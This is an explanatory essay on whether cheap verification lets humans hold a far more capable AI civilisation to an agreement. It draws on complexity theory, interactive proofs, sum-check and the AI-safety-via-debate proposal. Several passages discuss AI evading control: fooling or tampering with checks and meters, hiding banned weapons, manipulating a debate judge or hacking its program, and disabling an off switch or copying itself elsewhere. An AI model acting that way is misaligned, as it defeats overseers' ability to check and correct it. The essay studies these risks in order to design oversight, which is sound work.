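# Verification as leverage for weaker parties over stronger minds

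## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it. The standard example is factoring. Multiplying two large prime numbers (whole numbers greater than 1 that only 1 and themselves divide) is quick, but if the product is large enough, nobody knows how to recover the primes from it on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time. RSA, one of the most widely used methods of encryption, depends on this difference. The difference may also matter for how humans deal with AI systems far more capable than themselves. People who could never do what such a system does might still be able to check what it has done, which might help them hold it to an agreement.

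Factoring a large number takes far more computation than checking the factors. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, a 250-digit number from a public list of challenges. According to LORIA, a French computing laboratory, the work took roughly 2,700 core-years, or one processor core running for 2,700 years. A member of that team estimates, in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, that the next number, RSA-260, should take about three times as much computation. Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored it in September 2026 and posted one of its factors, a 130-digit number, on X with almost no account of his method. Without knowing the method, anyone could divide RSA-260 by Lu's number and see that there was no remainder, a check that Scientific American calls "child's play". Sixteen days later, Weis (2026) gave both factors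 of a 270-digit number in *RSA-896*. Weis had used Anthropic's model Claude and, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, some idle graphics processors.

AI is making factoring easier. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to reduce the work needed to attack 1024-bit RSA keys, though Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that a 2048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times the effort of RSA-260, which has 862 bits. That estimate assumes that nobody finds a much better algorithm or builds a large enough quantum computer, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The example interests people who expect to deal with a cleverer party because multiplication stays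 just as easy for everyone else, however clever the solver is.

### The basic terms

Computer scientists call the party that makes a claim and tries to get it accepted the *prover*, and the party that decides whether to accept it the *verifier*. In the cases that matter here, the prover is more capable than the verifier, and the verifier has no reason to trust it. Lu was a prover, and anyone with a calculator program that could handle long numbers was a verifier.

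A good check is complete and sound. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a true claim succeeds, as correct factors always pass a multiplication check. *Soundness* means that no prover, however clever, can get a false claim past the verifier, except with a small probability that the verifier knows in advance. For multiplication that probability is zero, since wrong factors never give the right product. Checks that rely on random questions leave a small chance of error, which the verifier can reduce by asking more questions.

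Both properties concern the claim as written. The *specification* is the exact statement that the verifier checks, and it can differ from what people meant. Suppose a customer wants the prime factors of RSA-260 but asks only for two whole numbers whose product is RSA-260. A prover can answer with 1 and RSA-260 itself, which passes the check but is useless to the customer.

*Compliance* means acting as the terms of an agreement require. *Leverage* is the ability to withhold something the other party needs, or to impose a consequence it wants to avoid. The original RSA challenge combined a check with leverage on a small scale. RSA Security published a list of numbers in 1991 and offered cash prizes for their factors. It could check submitted factors by multiplying them, and it could withhold the prize until someone sent correct ones. The prizes gave solvers a reason to do so. If solvers had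 not wanted the money, the company could still have checked factors, but it would have had no leverage to get correct ones.

The *capability gap* is the difference between what an AI can work out and do and what humans can work out and do with tools they trust. The definition includes tools because a person with a reliable computer can check far more than one with a pencil. *Technological maturity* is the state in which somebody has developed nearly every technology that is physically possible and useful. Until then, the side that is behind can hope to catch up by building better tools. At maturity few better tools remain to build, so a gap that still exists may never close.

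### An agreement with an AI civilisation

Suppose an AI civilisation, meaning a large population of AI systems with its own economy, makes an agreement with humanity. It promises to leave humans a fixed share of energy and computing power, and not to build a named class of weapon. A verifier would have to do very different things to check these two terms.

The AI civilisation can show that it is meeting the energy and computing term. Humans can put meters on the power lines that reach them, and they can run their own programs on the computers to see how much work the machines do. But if the term promises a share, such as a tenth of all energy, humans also need to know the total, and an undeclared power station would make the true total larger than the declared one. The parties could instead agree on a fixed quantity of power. Humans would then not need to know the total, but their share would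 shrink if the AI economy grew.

The weapons term requires that there be no weapons anywhere, whether in a factory, in a tunnel or, if the civilisation spreads that far, on an asteroid. Inspectors can prove a breach by finding one weapon, but they can't prove compliance by finding empty buildings, however many they search. Cook makes the general point about mathematical problems in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Anyone can prove that a solution exists by producing one, but someone who wants to prove that none exists has to answer the question "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?"

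A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a problem has no solution without a search through every case. For example, no numbers *x* and *y* satisfy the three conditions *x* ≥ 2, *y* ≥ 2 and *x* + *y* ≤ 3, because adding the first two gives *x* + *y* ≥ 4, which contradicts the third. This addition is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a verifier confirm an answer quickly, in this case that there is no solution. It works because the three conditions are the whole problem. For the weapons term, humans would need something similarly complete, such as a full account of some rare material that every weapon of the named class requires. The AI civilisation would supply most of the figures in that account.

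### The five premises

The argument that verification gives the weaker party lasting leverage needs five premises.

1. **For a wide class of questions, checking an answer costs far less than finding one.** If this were false, people too weak to find an answer would usually be too weak to check it, and they would have only the AI's word.
2. **People can write the terms that matter so that questions about compliance fall in that class.** Otherwise cheap checks would exist only for questions, like factoring, that the agreement is not about.
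3. **The stronger party cannot fool the check or corrupt it.** Otherwise a verdict of compliance would carry no information.
4. **A detected breach costs the stronger party more than it gains.** Otherwise the stronger party could break the agreement in full view.
5. **Premises 1 to 4 still hold if the capability gap is permanent.** Otherwise the agreement would protect humans only while they had some prospect of catching up.

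Factoring is a hand-picked example, so premise 1 needs more support. Cook gives several more examples. A student can check a textbook's solution to a differential equation by substituting it into the equation, without knowing how the solution was found. Proving that a large number is prime takes a lot of computation, but it can produce a certificate that others can verify quickly. In linear programming, a common method for problems such as allocating limited supplies at the lowest cost, a powerful machine can find the best plan together with a certificate that a phone could check. These examples are varied, but they are all mathematical, and an agreement about power stations and weapons is not, so premise 2 has to be a separate premise.

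Premise 3 covers two different failures. A prover can fool a check by sending false evidence that passes, or corrupt it by tampering with whatever does the checking. No prover can fool a correct multiplication, but if the verifier borrows the prover's calculator, the prover could have tampered with it. In the running example, the meters on the power lines play the calculator's role, so it matters a great deal who built them.

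The argument needs all five premises, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave premise 1 an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each later premise an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, would give the whole argument a chance of about one in three. But the premises could hold for some terms of the agreement and fail for others. Humans might be able to enforce the delivery of power but not the ban on weapons. They would then have some leverage, though perhaps not over the terms they cared about most.

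### Human oversight as an interactive proof

Several researchers have compared human oversight of AI with an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by how well a human can supervise an AI training on them. A human can demonstrate some tasks and can judge others without being able to perform them, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. They liken these two kinds of task to P and NP, the classes of problems whose answers a computer can find quickly and can check quickly, respectively. For harder tasks, where a person cannot judge even a finished answer without help, they propose *debate*, in which two AI agents argue before a human judge and only one can win. They illustrate the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero,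 a superhuman program, is good, but if a second copy of AlphaZero replies and the two play to the end, the novice can count the score.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical question for each setting and describe their arguments from complexity theory as "analogies only". In their one small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with random pixels, and 88.9 per cent of the time when an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing them. The liar could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them, whereas an AI civilisation could lie when describing its own factories. Irving and colleagues also warn that a strong enough AI might talk the judge into something dangerous or hack the program that runs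 the debate, a danger that falls under premise 3.

Aaronson drew the comparison directly in November 2022, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, listed interactive proofs as the sixth of eight approaches to aligning a powerful AI, and recalled that OpenAI's staff had used the same comparison when they first proposed the job. (The abstract of another Aaronson lecture, Stony Brook University's *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, mentions areas such as watermarking and interpretability, but not interactive proofs.) The main obstacle Aaronson saw belongs under premise 2. Computer scientists mostly know how to verify a program when they can state mathematically what it should do, but Aaronson says of requirements like being nice to humans, or not killing them, that "these are really hard concepts to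 make mathematically precise". A quantity of electrical power is much easier to make precise, which is a reason to bargain over narrow terms. However, an AI could keep every one of those terms and still do harm by some means that nobody had thought to name.

Later work has made the comparison more exact. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the debaters' computing power, which the 2018 theory left unlimited. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) casts the AI model as the prover and the human as the verifier, and returns to a single prover. Chen and colleagues doubt that people can count on having two equally able AIs of which one is truthful. They also explain that the older theorems do not simply carry over, because those theorems assume a task with an exact mathematical description, such as a computer program. Whether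 every passage of a long legal contract is correct depends instead on human judgement, which they treat as an *oracle*, a source of answers that the parties can query but cannot look inside.

This research is about people supervising models they are training. In a debate, the judge's verdict decides which agent gets the reward, so the human has leverage from the start. An AI civilisation with its own power stations needs no reward from a human judge. The theorems can therefore be relevant to premises 1 to 3, but they do not support premise 4. Aaronson met the same difficulty with the off switch, the simplest form of leverage. According to the lecture, the standard reply is that an AI smarter than its operators would foresee the attempt to use the switch and disable it, or would already have copied itself elsewhere. When asked about AIs that design other AIs, Aaronson wanted humans to keep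 judging each new system with help from the earlier ones. He also granted that people might someday be unable to judge a new AI even with all the help they wanted, and that one could then argue that AI had superseded them.

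## When checking a solution is easier than finding it

Computer scientists have an exact version of premise 1, and a puzzle with three switches shows how it works. Each switch, *x*, *y* or *z*, can be on or off, and the task is to find a setting that obeys four rules:

1. *x* is on or *y* is on.
2. *x* is off or *z* is on.
3. *y* is off or *z* is off.
4. *x* is on or *y* is off.

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 settings. Trying them one by one shows that seven break at least one rule, which leaves only *x* on, *y* off and *z* on. Someone who already has that setting can confirm that it works by reading the four rules once.

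The puzzle is a small case of *satisfiability*, or SAT. In the version called 3-SAT, no rule names more than three switches. Every extra switch doubles the number of possible settings, so 300 switches have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer that tried a billion billion settings a second would need more than 10⁶⁴ years to try them all. But checking one proposed setting against 1,200 rules means looking up at most 3,600 switch positions, which a patient person could do in an afternoon.

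Complexity theorists call an algorithm quick if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *P* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a quick algorithm can answer. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a short certificate that a verifier can check quickly, and no certificate passes when the answer is "no". An NP check is complete and sound by definition. For SAT, the question is whether any setting obeys all the rules, and the certificate is a setting that does. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the verifier can quickly answer the question without a certificate. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P, which is the P versus NP question.

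Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives a more familiar example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Suppose a Meta employee has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but anyone with the friendship data can check a proposed list by looking up its 44,850 pairs. Fortnow explains that a fast way to solve this problem, SAT, planning shortest routes or any of tens of thousands of others would give a fast way to solve them all. Theorists call these problems *NP-complete*, and their number and variety give premise 1 much broader support than factoring alone.

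### What P ≠ NP would and would not give

Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP. If they are right, every quick algorithm for SAT fails on some sets of rules. But this covers only the worst case. The sets of rules people actually meet may still be easy, and we would not know how large a puzzle must be before it becomes hard. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that good tools can now solve many practical cases of NP-complete problems, or come close. It is also possible that P = NP but the algorithm is too slow to use. A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that factoring is hard, because nobody has shown factoring to be NP-complete.

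Whether P = NP matters less to the weaker party than it does to cryptography, which relies on problems that an opponent cannot solve. A person can check a setting of 300 switches in an afternoon either way, so they don't have to take the AI's word for it. If finding a working setting is hard, the AI can supply one for the person to check. If P = NP and the algorithm is fast enough to use, the person can find a setting without the AI.

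In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the *exponential-time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2 to the power *cn* steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of switches and *c* is some fixed number above zero. This is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which remains open. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new algorithm's exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*, roughly as *n* × log log *n* / √log *n*. This has no practical effect on a puzzle with 300 switches. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm just tries every setting unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses (switches and rules).

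The refutation still matters as evidence about expert opinion. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published an old list of reasons for believing hardness conjectures on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. One reason was that many people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. Gasarch had given that reason for P ≠ NP and for two narrower conjectures, about finding three numbers that add up to zero and about finding shortest paths through a network. In October, an Anthropic model supplied the crucial idea for refuting both of the narrower conjectures. Decades of failed human effort are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. Gasarch had a better reason for P ≠ NP, which is that a quick algorithm for SAT would also solve every other problem in NP, and nothing comparable was true of the other two.

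Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP, but they have opposite expectations about a proof. In October, Aaronson pointed out in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* (2026) that P versus NP was not among the hundreds of problems OpenAI's model had just solved, "surely not for lack of trying". Seven weeks later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he reported feeling for the first time that a proof "is not far". His view changed after AI produced several proofs that certain calculations cannot go faster than some limit. One of them established the best possible speed for multiplying tables of numbers as the tables grow. Aaronson had never expected a limit of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

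On 3 December Fortnow predicted, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". A proof that P ≠ NP has to rule out every quick algorithm, including every possible neural network, and Fortnow sees no good way to do that. In November, AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, a version of the question for computations that use only addition and multiplication. But Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such computations may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so the method does not carry over. A reader named Patrick objected, under Fortnow's December post, that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months. Anyone as confident as Fortnow would then have to believe that humans would not have settled the question in centuries either. The objection is a good one, but a proof would add little support for premise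 1, because it would confirm what most theorists already assume and would concern only the worst case.

### A breach and the absence of a breach

The switch puzzle becomes unsolvable if we add a fifth rule: *x* is off, or *y* is on, or *z* is off. The only setting that satisfies the first four rules breaks this one. A short argument also proves that no setting works. If *x* were off, rule 1 would need *y* on and rule 4 would need *y* off, so *x* must be on. Rule 2 then requires *z* to be on and rule 3 requires *y* to be off, which breaks rule 5. For larger puzzles with no solution, nobody knows whether such a short argument always exists.

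*Co-NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "no" has a short certificate that a verifier can check quickly. "Do all settings of these switches fail?" belongs to it, since a single setting that works proves the answer is "no". *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) gives the example of checking an electronic circuit. One input that produces the wrong output proves the circuit faulty, but calling the circuit correct is a claim about every possible input, and a circuit with 64 input wires has about 18 billion billion of them.

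Some questions have short certificates for both answers. For example, a number's complete list of prime factors proves whether or not it has a prime factor below some limit. Most theorists believe that for many co-NP questions, a true "yes" can lack any short certificate. This belief is stronger than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, a quick algorithm could answer every co-NP question without certificates.

The energy term in the running example is easy to check if it promises a fixed quantity. The certificate is a set of meter readings, which the verifier adds up. The weapons term resembles a co-NP question. The location of one weapon is a short certificate of a breach, but there may be no certificate that no weapon exists. Inspectors are also worse off than someone with an unsolvable switch puzzle, who can see every rule.

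Other terms fall between these two. Suppose the agreement also covers the program that controls the power lines, and humans have its full code. A sequence of sensor readings that makes the program cut off the supply is a short certificate of a fault. If there are too many sequences to try, testing can't rule out a fault. But humans can insist on a program simple enough to prove that it never cuts off the supply, and refuse any program that comes without a proof. They can't do the same for the weapons term, because they can't make the solar system simpler to check.

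### Impagliazzo's five worlds

The typical case matters as well as the worst one, and Impagliazzo sorted the possibilities into five worlds, none of which anyone had ruled out. He illustrates them with a story about a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse. In the well-known original, the teacher asks the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and the young Gauss does it at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, Grouse becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss in front of the class by setting a problem he cannot solve. Grouse has to be able to present the answer afterwards, so the problem must have a short solution that is easy to check. Grouse is thus a weaker party facing a much stronger mind, and he can only choose questions and check answers.

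In *Algorithmica*, P = NP or something close to it holds. Grouse has no chance against Gauss, who can turn any method of checking a solution into a method of finding one. But Impagliazzo assumes that everyone in a world knows its algorithms, so Grouse could use this one too. A weaker party in Algorithmica could answer many questions without help, and could even establish that a circuit never fails. But it could not keep secrets, because anyone could break any code. It also could not identify a person or a computer by information alone, so it would have to rely on physical measurements and tamper-proof lines. For example, an AI civilisation could forge the signature on any digital meter reading, so humans would have to guard the entire wire from the meter.

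In *Heuristica*, hard cases exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that would occupy Gauss for more than a day, and a year to find one that would occupy him for more than a month. Automatic checking tools would work well on nearly everything that turns up by chance, but might fail on the products of a long search. In Impagliazzo's example, a tool that recognises correct circuits may work on most circuits but could fail on the smallest possible ones, which are the ones engineers want it for. An AI civilisation's designs would often come out of long searches, even if it had no wish to deceive anyone.

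Solving time could also build up. Impagliazzo supposes that solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and that each solution leads to the next problem. If the first problem takes a day to think up, it takes two days to solve. The second then takes three days to reach and six more to solve. The total time triples with each problem, and after ten problems it exceeds 160 years. A weaker party that could keep up with any single step of an AI's work might still fall far behind over a long series of steps.

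Impagliazzo considers *Pessiland* the worst of the five. Hard problems are easy to produce there, but *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, do not exist. Grouse can set problems that neither he nor Gauss can solve. A weaker party could check any certificate it received, but it could not create a hard test for the AI and know the answer in advance. It would have no useful cryptography, and its automatic tools might fail even on routine cases.

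The last two worlds in Fortnow's summary, *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Computational Complexity, 2004), both have one-way functions. *Minicrypt* lacks public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages over an open line, while *Cryptomania* has it. In either world, Grouse can finally get revenge by starting from an answer and building a problem that Gauss can't solve. If factoring is hard there, for example, Grouse can multiply two large primes and ask Gauss for the factors. Human inspectors in Minicrypt could build meters that sign their readings with signatures the AI could not forge. In Cryptomania, two inspectors who had never met could also agree on a secret while the AI listened.

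People who use the internet today act as if they lived in Cryptomania. Nobody has proved that they do, and in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. In all five worlds, checking a certificate for an NP problem takes little computation. The worlds differ in whether humans can also set tests and protect their instruments, which matters more for premise 3 than for premise 1.

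### Ordinary work and the choice of examples

Complexity theory deals with precisely stated questions. Most of what people ask of each other is vaguer, and two AI alignment researchers disagree about whether the theory's lesson about checking applies to those requests too. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, holds that checking is far easier than producing in nearly every field of research. John Wentworth, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks this belief is badly wrong and is the main source of their differences over AI.

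Wentworth's evidence comes from ordinary household goods, such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator. Wentworth predicts that anyone who researched one of these at length would usually find flaws that the buyer had not noticed but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. One commenter replied that learning more about popular products had mostly turned up clever features, and that a buyer with little time needs a good product, even if a long investigation could improve it. Wentworth considers the claim testable, but very costly to test. Neither side had a systematic count, so these examples are weak evidence for either view.

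Wentworth has a stronger argument about where the intuition comes from. People delegate tasks whose results they can judge, because those are the easiest to describe, buy and sell. Their experience of delegation therefore comes mostly from checkable tasks, and they can learn little from it about tasks that are hard to check.

Wentworth uses computer programs that halt (eventually stop running) to show that checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write one, such as a program that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. Christiano replies that the customer can ask for something easier to check. If a customer orders a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall, checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take a precise instrument, and perhaps a debate about what "tall" means, but the customer can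 ask for a taller pile. A customer who receives a baffling program can likewise send it back and ask for one that obviously halts.

Under the customer's rule, the customer will send back some programs that do halt because nobody can see that they do. The check gives up some completeness to keep its soundness, which is often a worthwhile tradeoff. Similarly, it is easy to make a large number by multiplying two primes, but hard to recognise the result as a product of two primes. If the person who made the number must also supply the primes, recognising it becomes easy. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that can tell whether any program halts from the program alone, but a verifier can still require each program to come with a short proof that it halts.

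Wentworth replies that the main difficulty arises with an adversary. A customer can send back a borderline-looking pile of sand, but an adversary will search for cases that look fine to the customer and to the customer's instruments. Christiano accepts that an attacker needs to hide only one flaw while a defender has to watch everywhere, but the defender can have another AI look for the flaw. It is usually quite easy to confirm a security hole that somebody has pointed out, even though it is very hard to tell whether a program has one. Christiano asks for an example of a hole that would be hard to confirm even after somebody pointed it out. Wentworth answers that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of known examples proves little.

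This is the asymmetry of co-NP again. A reported hole is a short certificate of a fault. If an AI keeps reporting holes and humans keep fixing them, the program will improve, but this will never show that no holes remain. Christiano's answer works if the searcher wants to report the flaw and is about as able as the party that hid it, but the ease of checking reports guarantees neither condition. Wentworth's reply has a weakness too, because if the absence of counterexamples is almost no evidence, it is hard to see how experience could ever show that a method of checking works.

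The two also mean different things by the slogan. Wentworth takes Christiano to believe that checking is "easy", which is a stronger claim than that it is easier than producing. Suppose that checking a piece of work always takes a thousandth of the effort of doing it. Work that would take a human expert 1,000 years then takes one year to check, but work that would take a million years takes 1,000 years to check, which people cannot do even though checking is still much easier than doing the work. Factoring avoids this problem because the effort of multiplying the factors depends on how long they are, not on how much effort went into finding them.

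Several of Wentworth's other examples raise a different difficulty. A commenter had asked whether advanced AI would work on problems outside NP, and Wentworth replied that most real problems are outside it. A shopper cannot write down a test that a refrigerator passes only if it is the best one by the shopper's own long-term values. A client cannot easily state everything that a contractor's code should do. If 100 workers each make one part of a product and it fails, a worker may not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether his own part was sound. Another commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator is not a problem in the sense of complexity theory, because nobody can describe even a slow computation that would solve it. The objection is right about the refrigerator, so that example belongs under premise 2, which concerns whether people can write down what they want, rather than premise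 1. The workers' standard may be clear, but they may lack the evidence to tell whether their parts met it.

Jason Wei, an AI researcher, describes how the difficulty of checking relative to solving varies by task in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. A Sudoku solution is far quicker to check than to find. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Some claims take much longer to check than to make. Anyone can recommend a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years. Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases save reading a program line by line.

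Wei's *verifier's law* is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei's five conditions for verifiability are that people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked from best to worst. The delivery of power meets all five. The weapons ban does badly on most of them because an inspection is slow and covers only one site, and finding one building empty is poor evidence about the next one.

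Wei's law is about training, but if it is right, AI becomes most capable first at the tasks that people can check, which is fortunate for a weaker party. The record of AI success would then come largely from such tasks, so Wentworth's warning about pre-selected examples would apply to that record too. The fourth condition needs particular care, because training favours whatever passes the check. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can see that the pages load and the photographs appear, but can't tell by clicking around whether the code is free of security holes, as Wentworth's client needs it to be.

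### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 holds in a narrower form. Checking can take little effort, however hard the search was, when the question is exact, the verifier has access to the facts the question refers to, and the certificate is short enough for humans and their tools to process. This is true for a great many questions, and it does not depend on whether P ≠ NP. It works much better for claims that something exists than for claims that it doesn't. To check that something doesn't exist, humans need a proof, or they need to have restricted the AI beforehand to designs simple enough to have one.

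The promise of a fixed amount of power fits this narrower premise well. Under the weapons ban, humans could easily check a report of a hidden weapon, but someone would first have to find the weapon and be willing to report it.

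## How a weak questioner can test a far stronger prover

A certificate is a one-way message from the prover to the verifier. In 1985 two groups of computer scientists worked out what a verifier could gain by also asking questions. By asking random questions, a verifier can check many claims that something does not exist, the kind of claim certificates handle worst, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

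Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined the *interactive proof*. The prover can compute anything, while the verifier can only do quick computations and toss coins. They exchange messages until the verifier accepts or rejects the claim. In a common version of the definition, the verifier must accept a true claim at least two thirds of the time if the prover is honest, and may accept a false claim at most one third of the time, whatever the prover does. The exact fractions hardly matter, because the verifier can repeat the test and go with the majority.

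László Babai presented a similar definition at the same conference, with King Arthur as the verifier and the wizard Merlin as the prover. Arthur has to show Merlin every coin he tosses, while the verifier of Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff may keep its coins secret. Both definitions need randomness. Without it, a prover could predict every question and write out the whole conversation in advance as an ordinary certificate, so interaction would add nothing to NP.

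### A test with a secret coin

Suppose a man says he can taste the difference between two brands of cola. A friend who can't taste any difference can still test him. She repeatedly pours one at random, out of his sight, and asks which it is. If he can tell them apart, he will be right every time. If both bottles hold the same drink, he will be right about half the time, however good his palate is.

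Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson applied this idea to graphs. A *graph* is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A renaming that works is a short certificate that two graphs are isomorphic. No one has found a comparable kind of certificate that works for every non-isomorphic pair, and checking every renaming is impractical even for graphs with fifty points, which have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible renamings.

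A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles make a small example. Both graphs have six points, six lines and two lines at every point, so simple counts don't distinguish them. A prover who claims that they are not isomorphic can convince the verifier as follows:

1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret and picks the ring for heads or the triangles for tails.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
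3. The prover names the graph that the verifier started from.
4. The verifier compares the answer with the coin. It rejects the claim after one wrong answer and accepts it after 40 right ones.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the prover can always answer correctly, if necessary by trying every renaming. If they are isomorphic, shuffling either one is equally likely to produce any given copy, so the verifier's message carries no information about the coin. The prover can then only guess, however intelligent it is, and its chance of guessing right 40 times in a row is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The verifier only has to toss coins and shuffle names, and never needs a method for comparing large graphs.

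### Adding up a formula with sum-check

The graph test relies on a special property of graphs. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published the *sum-check protocol*, which works for any claim about the total of a formula over all its inputs. Many questions about whether something is absent take this form. For the power-line control program in the running example, a proof that the number of faulty sensor readings is zero would establish their absence, which testing can't do.

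Suppose that the program reads three sensors, *x*, *y* and *z*, each of which is 0 or 1, and that it cuts the supply if *x* and *y* are both 1 or if *z* is 1. The formula *xy* + *z* − *xyz* equals 1 for every setting that cuts the supply and 0 for every other setting. Its total over the eight settings is therefore the number of settings that cut the supply, which is 5. (To build such a formula, replace "*a* and *b*" with *ab*, "*a* or *b*" with *a* + *b* − *ab*, and "not *a*" with 1 − *a*.)

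The prover claims the total is 5, and the verifier wants to check this without trying every setting. Both do arithmetic on a dial with 101 positions, numbered 0 to 100, so 101 is the same as 0 and −10 is the same as 91. Because 101 is prime, division also works, and mathematicians call such a system a *finite field*.

In round 1 the prover leaves *x* open, adds up the formula over the four settings of *y* and *z*, and sends the result, *x* + 2. The verifier puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, adds the two values and gets 2 + 3 = 5, as claimed. It then picks a random value for *x*, say 4. The prover's expression gives 6, so the prover now has to show that the total over *y* and *z* is 6 when *x* is 4. The next two rounds do the same with *y* and *z*.

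| Round | The prover sends | Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | Random pick | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x* + 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | *x* = 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 4*y* + 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 | *y* = 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 − 11*z* | 12 + 1 = 13 | *z* = 2 | −10 |

Finally, the verifier puts *x* = 4, *y* = 3 and *z* = 2 into the original formula. It gets 12 + 2 − 24 = −10, which matches the prover's last claim, so it accepts. The formula has a value at *x* = 4 even though no sensor can read 4, and the verifier can use such values to test all eight settings at once.

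A prover that wants to understate the danger might claim a total of 4. The true expression for round 1 would fail the first check, so the prover has to send a false one, such as 2*x* + 1, which gives 1 + 3 = 4. When the verifier picks 4, the false expression gives 9 and the true one gives 6. The prover must justify 9, so it has to lie again, perhaps with 5*y* + 2. At *y* = 3 that gives 17 instead of 13. In round 3 it might send 3*z* + 7, which gives 13 at *z* = 2. The verifier works out the formula itself, gets −10 and rejects the claim.

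The liar could have escaped if a false expression had agreed with the true one at the verifier's random pick. The pick would have had to be 1 in the first round, 100 in the second or 22 in the third. Other lies could have escaped at other picks, but at most one per round, because two different straight lines meet at most once.

More generally, two different polynomials of degree *d* (with no power higher than *d*) agree in at most *d* places. The chance that any prover gets a false total past the verifier is therefore at most

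number of variables × degree ÷ field size,

where the degree is the highest power of any one variable. For the three sensors this is 3 × 1 ÷ 101, or about 3 per cent. For 100 variables, degree 3 and a field of about 2⁶¹ numbers, it is 300 ÷ 2⁶¹, or roughly one in 7.7 quadrillion. The formula then has 2¹⁰⁰ settings, about 10³⁰, but the prover sends only four numbers in each of 100 rounds. The verifier needs about 300 multiplications, plus whatever it takes to work out the formula once.

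The dial must have more positions than the largest possible total. Otherwise, a count that went exactly once round would look like zero. A verifier counting faults over 2¹⁰⁰ settings should use a larger dial, perhaps with 2¹²⁷ positions, which also makes a successful lie much less likely.

### What IP = PSPACE means

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to a much larger class of questions. *IP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an interactive proof can convince a quick verifier of every true "yes". *PSPACE* is the class of questions that a computer can answer, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE includes NP and co-NP, because a computer can try every possible certificate in turn and reuse the same memory. Shamir proved that IP and PSPACE are the same class.

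One example is the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones. The question is whether the first player can force a win from a given position. If an AI beats a person a thousand times, that shows it is the better player, but an interactive proof would show that the position is a win against every possible opponent, including opponents stronger than the AI. The claim has the form "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move such that …". Shamir turned each "there is" and "for every" into arithmetic that a version of sum-check can handle, with extra steps to stop the polynomial's degree from doubling each time.

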